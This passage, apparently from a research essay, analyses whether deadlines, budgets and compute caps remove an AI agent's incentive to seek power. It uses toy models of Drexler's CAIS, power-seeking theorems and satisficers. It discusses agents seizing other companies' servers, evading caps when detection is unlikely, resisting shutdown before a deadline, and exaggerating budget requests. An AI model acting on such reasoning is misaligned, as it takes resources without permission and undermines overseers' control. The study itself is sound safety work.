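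This difference caused some confusion when readers debated Drexler's report in 2019. His defenders used "bounded utility function" for an objective that counts only certain results within a limited scope and time, while another reader first took it to mean a function with a maximum value. A critic asked whether a service with such an objective would seize extra resources if it could. One defender, who had a finite horizon in mind, answered that it would, but hoped it could not seize a great many resources and use them productively before the horizon ended.

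A bounded task therefore has a finite horizon but may not have a ceiling. The theater could set both by asking the agent to sell up to 500 tickets by Friday. But software can't enforce either one the way it enforces a timeout, because both depend on the objective the agent is actually pursuing.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long the system can work | The number of agents working at once, and their speed |
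| Serial steps | The length of any one chain of reasoning | The number of chains running in parallel |
| Total compute or tokens | The total amount of calculation | How the system divides it between long and short chains, and what its actions cost other people |
| Actions or tool calls | How often the system acts through its tools | How much each action does, and how much reasoning comes before it |
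| Money | Whatever spending the cap counts | What the money buys, and any costs the cap doesn't count |
| Finite horizon | Which results count, by when they happen | How much the system can gain before the end |
| Ceiling on value | The most the system can gain in total | When it gains it, and what it uses to make success more certain |

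## Does a deadline remove the gain from acquiring more means?

An agent whose task ends at 5 p.m. has no use for a machine that arrives at 6 p.m., but it may benefit from one that arrives at 9:10 a.m. A small model shows how much of the day the agent can spend acquiring such machines and still benefit from them overall.

### The deadline model

Suppose an agent produces one unit of useful work an hour, and only work finished within T hours counts. If it starts working straight away, it produces T units. It could instead spend the first s hours acquiring extra capacity that makes it m times as fast for the rest of the task, and produce m(T − s) units. Acquiring the capacity pays when m(T − s) is greater than T, that is, when

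s < T(1 − 1/m)

The table gives the longest an agent can spend acquiring capacity before it would have done better to start working immediately. For an eight-hour task and a tenfold speedup, this threshold is 7.2 hours. An agent that spent seven hours acquiring computers and one hour working would produce 10 units of work instead of 8. If acquiring them took one hour, it would produce 70. For a six-minute task with the same speedup, the threshold is 5.4 minutes.

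| Length of task | Capacity doubles its speed | 10 times its speed | 100 times its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 second | 1.8 seconds | 1.98 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 7.2 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 27 days | 29.7 days |

A deadline rules out only the means that are slow to acquire. Building a factory takes months or years, so an agent with an eight-hour task gains nothing by starting one, however productive it would be. Renting cloud servers takes minutes, and starting another copy of a program on a running machine takes seconds. Both fit into eight hours, and starting copies fits into six minutes. Hardly anything fits into the two seconds it takes to translate a sentence, so translation is a favorable example for Drexler. The same deadline also rules out less as services get faster. Eight hours was once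 too short for most people to get another computer.

The model assumes that the agent stops working while it acquires capacity, but often it doesn't have to. Suppose ordering servers takes 15 minutes of the agent's time, and they arrive six hours after it starts the order. The agent works at its ordinary speed for the other 5.75 hours, then ten times as fast for the last two, and produces 25.75 units. Even a slow delivery is worth ordering if it arrives a little before the deadline.

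An agent can also use capacity to acquire more capacity, and this is the case in which the length of a task matters most. Suppose an agent starts with a capacity of one unit an hour and can double it every d hours by doing nothing else. If it grows for t hours of a T-hour task and works for the rest, it produces 2^(t/d) × (T − t) units. It produces the most if it stops growing about 1.44d hours before the deadline. If capacity doubles every hour and the task lasts eight hours, the best plan is to grow for about six and a half hours, which yields 136 units, 17 times what the agent would produce by working the whole time. In a sixteen-hour task the ratio is over 2,000, if nothing slows the doubling. But if each doubling takes a day, an agent with eight hours does best to start work at once.

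In both versions of the model, the agent gets credit for every extra unit of work, but many tasks involve a fixed amount. If the agent can comfortably finish by the deadline and gains nothing by finishing early, it has no use for more speed, though it might still want resources for checking its work. If it does gain from finishing early, the formula applies again, with the time the job would normally take in place of T.

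The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He argues that it would be irrational for this agent to develop advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would keep the customer waiting. This holds for means that are slow to acquire, but the same urgency gives the agent more reason to acquire means that save time overall. Suppose the errand takes 20 minutes on foot and a bicycle is four times as fast. The agent saves time if it can get a bicycle in less than 15 minutes, and it could take a neighbor's unlocked one in a few seconds.

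The time s has to include the time the agent needs to think of the means. The model also leaves out any cap or price on the extra capacity, either of which could remove the gain even with plenty of time.

### The hope that nothing useful is quick enough

Drexler's defender in the 2019 debate hoped there would be no ways to "seize and productively use tons of resources within the bound". In the model, this means hoping either that s is large, because seizing resources is slow, or that m is small, because the agent can't use them productively.

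It is reasonable to hope that m is small for some kinds of work. By Amdahl's law, extra copies can't quite double an agent's speed on a job that is half parallel, so in an eight-hour task, acquiring them is worthwhile only if it takes less than four hours. If they make the agent only 5% faster, as they might when it mostly waits for replies to its emails, that limit falls to 23 minutes. But if 95% of the job can run in parallel, acquiring a thousand copies can take almost the whole task and still be worthwhile.

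The hope that s is large is now harder to defend for agents that work through computers. An agent that can run commands on an internet-connected machine may need only a password and a few lines of code to seize more resources. Whether it can do so in time therefore depends on the access its operator gives it and on the security of the machines around it, and shortening the deadline from eight hours to four changes neither.

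The risk of being caught can remove the gain even when the means are quick to acquire. Suppose the operator catches the agent with probability q and cancels its work, so that it produces nothing. The attempt then increases the agent's expected output only if (1 − q) × m(T − s) is greater than T. Even if acquiring the capacity takes no time, (1 − q) × m has to be greater than 1. Catching nine attempts in ten is therefore enough to remove the gain from a tenfold speedup, and catching half is enough for a twofold speedup. This condition does not depend on T, so the detection rate needed is the same for short and long tasks.

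Gallow makes a more general version of this point. He writes that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. He accuses people who write about instrumental drives of assuming that whatever would be useful to have would also be rational to pursue. That assumption is most likely to be wrong in a short task, because the pursuit takes up a larger share of the available time.

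### Time in the power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. Each proof depends on a particular way of representing time, and none of them limits the agent to a fixed number of hours, but people sometimes cite the theorems as though they covered any capable agent.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves among a finite set of states forever and receives a reward in each. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A higher rate makes the agent more patient. The weights on all its steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so it looks ahead roughly ten steps with a rate of 0.9 and roughly a hundred with a rate of 0.99. In the paper's definition, a state has more power if an ideal agent starting from it could collect more reward on average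 across many different goals. An action is optimal for "most" goals if, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favor the action as oppose it.

A simpler example than theirs shows how the discount rate matters. An agent can go through a left door into a room, or through a right door into a corridor that leads to three more rooms one step later. It can stay in any room forever, but not in the corridor. Give each room and the corridor a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent with a rate of 0 cares only about its next step, so it compares the left room with the corridor and goes right half the time. An agent that cares only about its long-run average looks for the best of the four rooms and goes right three times in four. For any rate γ in between, the probability of going right is 1/2 + γ/4.

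We can also give this agent a deadline of N steps and no discounting. The probability of going right is then 3/4 − 1/(4N), which is 50% for one step, 62.5% for two and 72.5% for ten. Ten steps therefore produce nine-tenths of the increase above 50% that an endless task would. If the corridor takes k steps, the probability is 3/4 − k/(4N), so it depends on the share of the task spent in the corridor, just as the result in the deadline model depends on the ratio of s to T. An AI agent can take hundreds of steps in an hour, so a task that seems short to a person may leave plenty of time to walk down a corridor.

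Two of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every discount rate. For most goals, a state has at least as much power as another if the paths available from it include a copy of those available from the other. An agent also tends to choose the action that keeps this larger set of paths open. They describe the symmetries these results require as hard to satisfy, which is clear in short tasks because a copy has to match the original step by step. In the example, the rooms on the right don't count as a copy because they are one step further away than the room on the left. Most real means that take time to acquire wouldn't count either.

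Turner and colleagues' more widely applicable results are for a discount rate of exactly 1, where only the long-run average reward counts. Agents with this rate tend to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more places to stay, and to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown state leads nowhere else. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues show that their measure of power changes smoothly as the rate approaches 1, so an action that gains power at 1 also gains it at rates close enough to 1. They leave for future work whether the same is true of which actions are optimal. It is a conjecture that agents with rates near 1 would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

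The long-run results don't directly apply to a bounded task. An agent that maximizes only its average reward over endless time gives no weight to rewards during an eight-hour task. If every run ends in the same "switched off" state, every plan has the same long-run average, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. To apply the results, one has to add a clock to the environment and treat each possible outcome of the task as a separate final state. The agent then tends to favor early moves that leave more outcomes within reach when the clock runs out. This is some support for instrumental drives within a task, but not for drives that extend beyond it.

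### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use no discounting. They divide a model universe into regions, and only the state of those regions when the agent halts counts toward its goal. Some actions produce resources that the agent can use in other regions. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it causes no permanent loss of resources, such as making solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Suppose a cheap lunch in a region the agent doesn't care about supplies what it needs to do better elsewhere than it could without extra resources. They prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

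Drexler claims that a system with a bounded objective is indifferent to whatever lies outside its task. In the model, a system is free to take resources from any region it is indifferent to, so Drexler's condition that side effects be penalized is essential.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares let the agent act in every region at the same time, so gathering resources in one region never delays its work in another. In the deadline model, this would mean that acquisition takes none of the agent's working time. Their theorems would still hold with a fixed end, but fewer plans would qualify as cheap lunches, because by the end a plan would have to recover the resources it used. For example, solar panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them would not help an agent that has only a day.

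A deadline undermines their worked example more. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. In each region it can burn one bit per step to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions contain enough 0s, the agent burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't value. The proof supposes that a finished plan leaves two bits unburned, then adds steps to the end that burn one of them and spend the energy on changing a 0 elsewhere. A deadline may leave no time for those extra steps. If the unvalued region has 1,000 bits and the agent has ten steps, it can burn at most ten of those bits, or 1%.

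That protection comes from the rule of one bit per step, though, and a capable agent might find a way to speed up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modeling computing power by letting an agent act effectively only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. If those resources let it act on every turn, m is 100, and the agent gains by getting them even if that takes up nearly 99% of the task. They also say their model isn't suited to predicting when agents with limited reasoning would start to behave this way.

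### Random goals and a million steps

Gallow considers a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. In a sequence of choices, however, he finds a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. In his example, the agent can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It takes today's prize only if it likes that one better than all the later ones. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be its favorite, it waits on the first day four times in five. With two prizes, it waits half the time.

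Shortening the game therefore weakens the bias. Waiting in this game also carries no penalty unless the agent dislikes it, and random desires are as likely to favor delay as haste. In a task with a deadline, however, waiting uses up time the agent could spend producing something that counts.

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his examples included actions like improving technology. The reader proposed an environment with a million steps, in which spending one early step on better technology makes every later change to the world ten times as large. Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen there, because more plans begin this way but they also leave more to chance. The reader answered that neither consideration would apply if the number of available actions were fixed and the environment were fully predictable.

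This reply depends less on the task lasting a million steps than it seems to. In the deadline model, T is a million, s is 1 and m is 10. With the same s and m, the improvement would be worthwhile even in a task of two steps, since one large change is worth ten small ones. If the improvement took 1,000 steps, the task would have to last more than 1,111. The disagreement between Gallow and his reader is largely about how quickly an agent can improve its position, and an argument about randomly chosen goals can't settle that.

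### Options that a deadline closes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the idea while assuming less. His agent makes a limited number of choices in a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. Its power is the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can still bring about. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a branch that offers everything the other branch does and something more. If the branch expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take some risk to get it.

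A tree of this kind records the order of choices but not how long they take. It can still represent a deadline, because "finished by noon" and "finished by one" can be different outcomes. But an agent that spends an hour acquiring servers can no longer finish within that hour. It has gained some options and lost others, so Tarsney's strongest results don't apply. He acknowledges that most real choices involve such trade-offs, and proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations without some information about the agent's goals.

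He expects the theorems to be more predictive for agents that could get nearly complete control over events, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get that control. Agents already expect to do well on many short tasks. If an agent has a 98% chance of completing its task by ordinary means, even complete control adds at most two percentage points, and any attempt to get it that has more than a 2% chance of ruining the task would lower the agent's chance of success. An agent told to produce as much as possible by the deadline doesn't start out that close to the best possible result, so it has more to gain from control.

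Usefulness also only partly determines what an agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that it is much easier to show that power would help with a goal than to show that agents will pursue power, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. The agent in the deadline model cares only about units of work. One that also cared about staying within its permissions might not take the neighbor's bicycle.

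### Staying switched on until the end

An agent with a deadline still has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. If its goal requires some period of continued operation, it achieves less of that goal if it is shut down before the period ends (*The Veto Variable*, 2026). This follows from the goal itself and doesn't depend on the theorems about random goals.

In the deadline model, an agent switched off five hours into an eight-hour task loses three units of work, so it would gain by using ten minutes to prevent the shutdown if the attempt were likely to succeed. If it had already acquired a tenfold speedup, it would lose 30 units, so acquiring resources also gives the agent more to lose from interruption. The loss shrinks as the deadline approaches. Five minutes before the end, it is a twelfth of a unit for an agent without the speedup, and after the deadline it is zero.

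## Would a system with a fixed budget want a larger one?

A system that has almost certainly finished its task may still be able to use more resources to make success slightly more certain. This certainty argument applies even to goals with a ceiling, where doing more of the task doesn't raise the system's score.

### Making a modest goal more certain

Bostrom gives the example of an agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. He makes the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI whose programmer asks for one million paperclips. He argues that a reasonable AI would never give exactly zero probability to having failed, so it would keep checking.

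The AI's response depends on how the programmer phrases the goal. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) suggests that an AI told to make a million paperclips could make itself surer of reaching that number by producing extras. If the goal is *exactly* a million, extras would miss the target, so the AI would instead put resources into ever better computers for checking the total. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing equipment because each additional resource slightly raises its chance of settling one conjecture.

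Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument more precise in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example is the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in the film *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron with water. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so it gains nothing from filling a second cauldron. But if the broom maximizes its expected score, it will use any spare resources to raise the probability that the cauldron is full, even if it is already 99.9% sure. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks. In Soares's analysis, the goal is open-ended because the broom maximizes its expected score, even though the score itself is modest.

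Once the broom has a 99.9% chance of success, all the resources in the world can add at most a thousandth of the task's value. Checking the cauldron also helps only if the broom can still add water. Bostrom notes in his 2012 paper that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision, and his paperclip maker keeps testing so that it can correct any mistake it finds.

### What a price changes

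The certainty argument assumes that the extra resources cost the system nothing. To see what a price changes, suppose an agent that uses r units of a resource succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kr), where k measures how quickly the resource reduces the chance of failure. If success is worth V and the agent's objective subtracts λ for each unit, the expected score is

V(1 − e^(−kr)) − λr

The agent should continue until the next bit of the resource adds only as much value as it costs, which happens when kVe^(−kr) equals λ. The best amount is therefore

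r* = (1/k) ln(kV/λ)

as long as kV is greater than λ. Otherwise even the first bit costs more than it adds, and the agent does best to use none.

Suppose each hour of computing cuts the chance of failure to a tenth, so the agent has a 90% chance of success after one hour and a 99% chance after two. Here k is about 2.3. If success is worth $100 and computing costs $1 an hour, the agent should stop after 2.36 hours, with a 99.6% chance of success. If success is worth ten thousand times as much, $1 million, the agent should stop after 6.36 hours, only four hours later.

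Cutting the price to one cent an hour raises the best amount by only two hours, from 2.36 to 4.36. At a price of zero there is no best amount, because every extra hour adds some value. After ten hours the chance of failure is one in ten billion, and an eleventh hour still adds about nine billionths of a dollar.

The slow growth depends on the chance of failure falling quickly as computing increases. If the chance fell only in inverse proportion, so that ten times as much computing left a tenth of the risk, the best amount of computing would grow with the square root of V. A task ten thousand times as valuable would then justify a hundred times as much computing. The best amount would still be finite as long as computing had a positive price.

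Bostrom expects resources to become easier to acquire. He argues that a superintelligence with mature technology could gather the resources of much of the observable universe by building a single space probe that copies itself. Even if it cared only about one small region, it could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that plan for that region and defenses that protect it. He thinks it might keep adding these indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns.

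In the example, each hour is worth a tenth as much as the hour before, so the price would have to fall just as fast for the agent never to stop. A self-copying probe could make the price fall that fast, because the agent pays almost nothing after the first one. But the first probe still has to be worth its cost. If the agent already has a 99.9% chance of completing a $100 task, even unlimited free computing can add at most ten cents of expected value. A cost of eleven cents would make it stop, provided its objective counts that cost.

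### What a cap adds

Now suppose software stops the agent after R hours. If R is more than r*, the agent finishes before it reaches the cap and would gain nothing from a higher one. If R is less than r*, the agent would gain from more time, and the value of a slightly larger cap, per extra hour, is

kVe^(−kR) − λ

With a one-hour cap, this comes to about $22 an hour, so six more minutes would be worth almost $2. The table shows the most the agent in the example could gain if the cap were removed.

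| Cap | Chance of success if the agent uses all of it | Gain from removing the cap, at $1 an hour | Gain from removing the cap, with free computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 68.4% | $29.33 | $31.62 |
| 1 hour | 90% | $8.20 | $10.00 |
| 2 hours | 99% | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| 3 hours | 99.9% | $0 | $0.10 |

If computing has a price, the gain from a larger cap reaches zero at 2.36 hours. If computing is free, the gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the agent always has some reason to want a larger cap.

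*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general rule behind the table. If a system gains new options, keeps all its old ones and incurs no penalty for the change, the best result it can expect can't get worse but may not improve. The rule assumes the system makes the best possible use of its options, which a trained system may not do. When Liu and colleagues raised an agent's limit from 30 web searches to 100, it still made about 14.

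As in the deadline model, the risk of being caught and losing all its work can outweigh what the agent gains by evading the cap. At $1 an hour, an agent with a 30-minute cap would do better to evade it if the chance of being caught were below 30%. That threshold falls to about 8% with a one-hour cap and about 0.2% with a two-hour cap. Tighter caps therefore limit the agent more but also give it more reason to evade them. An operator who has put a price on computing can set the cap well above r*. The cap then doesn't restrict an agent that takes the price into account, but it still stops one whose objective turns out not to include the price.

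An agent can want a larger budget without seeking power. It can ask for one, and the operator can agree. Avilla's research agent, for instance, finished its report after she raised its cap from ten cents to $5. But wanting a larger budget could also lead an agent to exaggerate how much it needs, and a cap has no effect if the operator grants every request.

### Settling for enough

People often respond to the certainty argument by proposing a satisficer, a system that stops when the result is good enough, instead of a maximizer, which always looks for the best result it can get. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it has no reason to recount them.

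He worries about how a satisficer reaches its target. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected value, so by the satisficer's own measure, a maximizer is at least as good as another satisficer. If making paperclips takes a complicated plan and the system can easily rewrite itself, the simplest way to reach the target may be to become a maximizer, which would then make the plan.

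One of Armstrong's readers gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, who is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can turn them down to get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine because they meet her target, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average, which falls short of it. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and expect nine, which meets the target. Another reader objected that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine. It wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would be acting as a maximizer would.

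In the computing example, a satisficer that wants a 99% chance of success has no use for more than two hours. If its cap is one hour, it can't reach 99% and has as much reason to want a larger cap as a maximizer does. With a two-hour cap it has no such reason, but it also has no reason to avoid seizing another machine, because both plans reach the target. As a reader pointed out to Armstrong, the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which of several adequate plans it will choose. Choosing the plan that uses the fewest resources would settle this, but that again requires penalizing resource use. Another reader worried that a satisficer might build a maximizing helper that kept gathering resources after the satisficer had stopped.

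Sally's target can also go wrong because it applies to an average. A plan with a 10^(−100) chance of producing 10^101 paperclips produces ten on average, so it satisfies the target although it will almost certainly produce none. Designers could avoid this by counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome and maximizing the expected count. The agent would then reject the gamble, but the certainty argument would apply again, because the agent would have a reason to become ever surer that it had nine.

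### A limit in the goal or a limit in the way

One critic of Armstrong's post argued that the stopping point should be part of what the agent values. Otherwise, he said, the agent will treat it as an outside constraint and ignore it if it can. He compared Armstrong's satisficer to a supposedly honest man who really wants as much money as possible and can suspend the law whenever he likes.

The same distinction applies to budgets. A marathon runner and a courier may both cover 26 miles on foot, but only the courier would gain from a taxi. The runner wants to run the distance, while the courier just wants to arrive and has no car.

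Suppose two agents each have one hour of computing for a $100 task. The first scores $100 if the task gets done, and software stops it after an hour. The second scores $100 only if the task gets done with no more than an hour of computing, wherever the computing takes place. They behave alike as long as neither can change the limit. If they can change it, the first gains up to $10 by doing so, assuming computing is free, while the second gains nothing, because it scores nothing for finishing in a second hour. The certainty argument also fails for the second agent, because every recount uses up part of the hour.

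The second objective has to be worded exactly. "Within an hour" and "within the operator's limit" mean the same thing when the task starts, but an agent with the second wording gains if it can get the operator to raise the limit. Soares describes a similar difficulty with a button that suspends a system. If designers change the broom's score so that it earns 1 for a full cauldron when the button is off and 1 for being suspended when the button is on, the broom has a reason to influence whether anybody presses the button. It might also meet the technical definition of suspension while another program it has started fills the cauldron. Similarly, an agent whose budget counts only its own computing could get around the limit by having other programs do the work.

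Designers also can't easily tell which kind of agent they have trained. If software ended every training run after an hour, an agent that wanted success and an agent that wanted success within an hour would get the same scores. Designers could tell them apart only from runs where the agent had a chance to exceed the limit.

### What Drexler's argument needs

Drexler's claim that longer-term means waste resources in a bounded task assumes that the system has a reason to conserve resources. If an agent's objective ignores resource use and its budget is only an obstacle, unused computing capacity on someone else's server is an opportunity, however short the task. His argument therefore needs an objective that either includes staying within the budget or penalizes the use of every resource available to the system.

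He does ask for the price, and counts it among the "natural conditions for AI services". This is reasonable for developers who pay for computing and compete with others who do, because they have a commercial reason to train systems that do the job cheaply. The arithmetic suggests that even a small price in the objective keeps resource use modest. Bostrom allows for the same remedy in *Superintelligence*, where he exempts goals that penalize plans with very wide effects on the world.

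In *Comments on CAIS*, the researcher Richard Ngo describes Drexler's services as focused on their performance in the current episode, so they would gain nothing from a larger budget in the next one. They could still gain from a larger budget within the current episode, but a price on the extra budget can remove that gain.

It is difficult to charge the agent for every resource it might use. The operator's bill covers only computing on the operator's account. If the objective charges only for that computing, the agent could break into another company's server and use it for free. In the example, an agent paying $1 an hour expects a net score of $97.20, and free computing could raise it to almost $100, a gain of up to $2.80. At $10 an hour, the gain is about $18.

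Setting the price above the market rate, as Drexler suggests, also makes computing outside the account more attractive, so his separate charge for side effects would have to rise with the price. In the example, the expected charge for using another company's server would have to be at least $2.80 at the lower price and about $18 at the higher price.

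## How much computation does it take to find a power-seeking plan?

An agent that would gain by breaking into another company's server must first think of doing so, work out how, and judge whether the attempt is worthwhile. All of this takes computation, so a system trained to use little computation may be unable to form the plan, even if the plan would benefit the system.

Drexler argues that a high price on computation could prevent what he calls perverse plans, which reach a goal through unexpected mechanisms with surprising side effects. Such a plan requires information about the world outside the task, and enough capacity to model that world and search for ways to use it. He expects the price to remove both, so that planning either costs too much or needs resources the system doesn't have. Because developers wouldn't have to foresee a particular plan to prevent it, he thinks this could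 avoid risks that nobody has considered. He adds that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it communicates with other components.

How much protection this gives depends on how hard power-seeking plans are to find.

### Searching without a guide

Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions at each step. It has ten plans of one step, a hundred of two steps and a thousand of three. In general, b choices at each of d steps make b^d plans. An agent that can evaluate 10,000 plans can check every four-step plan but only a tenth of the five-step ones. Each further step takes ten times the budget, so a budget a million times as large adds six steps.

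This is the most favorable case for Drexler, because the agent doesn't know which actions are promising and can't tell whether a plan is working until the end. An agent that can immediately rule out eight of the ten actions has two choices at each step, so 10,000 evaluations cover every plan of 13 steps.

An agent also needs less computation if it can recognize a useful halfway point. With ten options at each step, there are 100 million eight-step plans, but an agent that knows what it needs to have after four steps can search for each half separately, which takes 20,000 evaluations in all. Things that are useful for many goals, such as a password or a faster machine, make good halfway points because the agent can count them as progress before it has decided what to do with them.

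An agent that acts, looks at the result and chooses again may not need a complete plan. If every step of a ten-step plan brings visible progress, comparing ten actions at each step takes 100 evaluations, while comparing every possible plan takes ten billion. This agent would miss plans that look like a loss at first, such as spending the first hour of an eight-hour task acquiring servers, unless it had learned to treat servers as progress.

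### When to stop looking

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald analyzed how long an agent should search in terms of the value of computation. Another calculation is worth doing only if it might change what the agent does and the expected improvement justifies the time and compute it uses.

Suppose a task is worth $100 and the agent's ordinary plan succeeds 95% of the time. Taking over a server would raise this to 99%, which adds $4 of expected value. If evaluating a plan costs a tenth of a cent, the search is worthwhile only if each evaluation has more than a 1-in-4,000 chance of finding the server plan. With ten choices at each step, blind search is worthwhile for a three-step plan, where the chance is 1 in 1,000, but not for a four-step plan, where it is 1 in 10,000. If the task were worth $1 million, ten thousand times as much, blind search would be worthwhile for plans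 of up to seven steps, only four more than before.

This rule describes an ideal planner, and language models don't reliably follow it. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allowed ten models at most 20 steps per round. Raising their reasoning effort from low to high significantly improved five of them and made no significant difference to four. The pass rate of the tenth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it used up its steps in repetitive loops of reasoning. It reached the 20-step cap in 91.9% of the rounds it failed.

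A larger reasoning budget can lead an agent to take more actions instead of thinking more about each one. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared reasoning settings on two benchmarks. At higher settings, agents on τ²-bench took almost the same number of turns but wrote more in each, while agents on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, took more turns. Each extra turn is another chance to come across something useful that the agent wasn't looking for, such as a password in a file, so a larger budget can give an agent more options without making it better at planning.

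### The cost of an unusual choice

Blind search treats every plan as equally likely to occur to the agent. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a model in which a plan takes more computation to choose if the agent was initially unlikely to choose it. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains that they took the mathematics from physics, where changing the state of a system requires work.

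The agent starts with a prior probability for each plan, which is roughly the chance that it would choose the plan without thinking. Thinking shifts these probabilities toward better plans, and larger shifts cost more. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) describes the quantity the agent maximizes as expected utility minus the information cost of the shift:

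score = Σ P(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

Q(a) is the prior probability of plan a, P(a) is its probability after thinking, and U(a) is its value. The number β converts information into value. With a higher β, the agent gives up less value for each unit of information, so it can think more.

When the score is at its maximum, moving a little probability from one plan to another makes no difference. This requires U(a) − (1/β) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) to be the same for every plan, and therefore

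P(a) is proportional to Q(a) × e^(βU(a))

An unusual plan has to be good enough to make up for its low prior. Suppose the ordinary plan has almost all the prior probability, and an unusual power-seeking plan has a prior probability of 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The agent is equally likely to choose either plan when β times the unusual plan's advantage is about 21, the natural logarithm of 2^30. A more familiar plan, with a prior of 2^(−5), or 1 in 32, needs a value of only about 3.5.

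In the $100 task, a plan that made success certain would have an advantage of $5 over the ordinary plan. When the agent can choose only between the ordinary plan and one power-seeking plan, and β is 1 per dollar, it chooses the power-seeking plan 83% of the time if that plan is the familiar one, and about once in seven million runs if it is the far-fetched one. The far-fetched plan's chance rises to 0.3% at a β of 3 and to over 98% at a β of 5. A modest increase in the capacity to think can therefore take such a plan from rare to almost certain, so its absence at one budget is weak evidence that it will be absent at a slightly larger one.

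The model measures information, not the number of plans an agent evaluates. An agent that drew plans at random from its prior would need about a billion draws on average to find the far-fetched plan and 32 to find the familiar one, but the model's measure is only six times as large for the far-fetched plan. That ratio is reasonable for an agent that can rule out half of the remaining plans at each step, since it would need 30 steps instead of 5, but it greatly understates the difference for an agent that relies on trial and error. It is also unclear what value of β would describe a language model, so the numbers illustrate how the prior matters and can't be used to predict what a particular system will do.

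### What makes a plan cheap to find

Human writing is full of people obtaining money, borrowing other people's passwords and evading guards, so a model that learned from this writing doesn't have to invent such plans. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) disguised trivial counting questions as famous puzzles and found that models readily turned to familiar solutions. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models recognized the Birthday Paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added distracting sentences that made the puzzle harder to recognize. By analogy, a situation that resembles a well-known story about a machine escaping its makers might prompt a model to plan an escape, though these questions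 tested only counting.

Training can also teach general shortcuts. Drexler's report describes "curiosity" methods, which developers use because agents struggle to learn long sequences of actions when only the final result is rewarded. These methods encourage agents to seek new experiences and explore actions that could matter for many goals. An agent trained this way may start a bounded task already knowing which means are generally useful. Shortcuts also make plans shorter. Installing a program on another machine may take dozens of commands, but an agent that has learned the routine can treat it as one action.

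Some ways to gain power take a single step. If an agent has 20 tools and one of them requests a larger budget, it will find that option within 20 evaluations. It will find any plan that uses two tools in turn within 400. The operator largely determines how much computation the search takes by choosing the agent's tools and what to leave on the machine.

Finally, many runs together can find what one run almost never would. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain plan, the chance that at least one run in a million produces it is

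1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

For ten million runs, it is over 99.99%. A cap on the computation in each run doesn't limit the number of runs. The table gives the corresponding figures for plans with different priors.

| Prior chance of choosing the plan | β × advantage needed to match the ordinary plan | Chance that the plan appears in a million runs if the agent doesn't think first |
|---|---|---|
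| 1 in 32 | 3.5 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1.05 million | 13.9 | 61% |
| 1 in 1.07 billion | 20.8 | 0.09% |

These figures assume that the runs are independent. A run that produces the plan must also carry it out within its own budget, and a plan that needs many runs to cooperate is much less likely to make any progress by luck.

### Does longer reasoning keep an agent on course?

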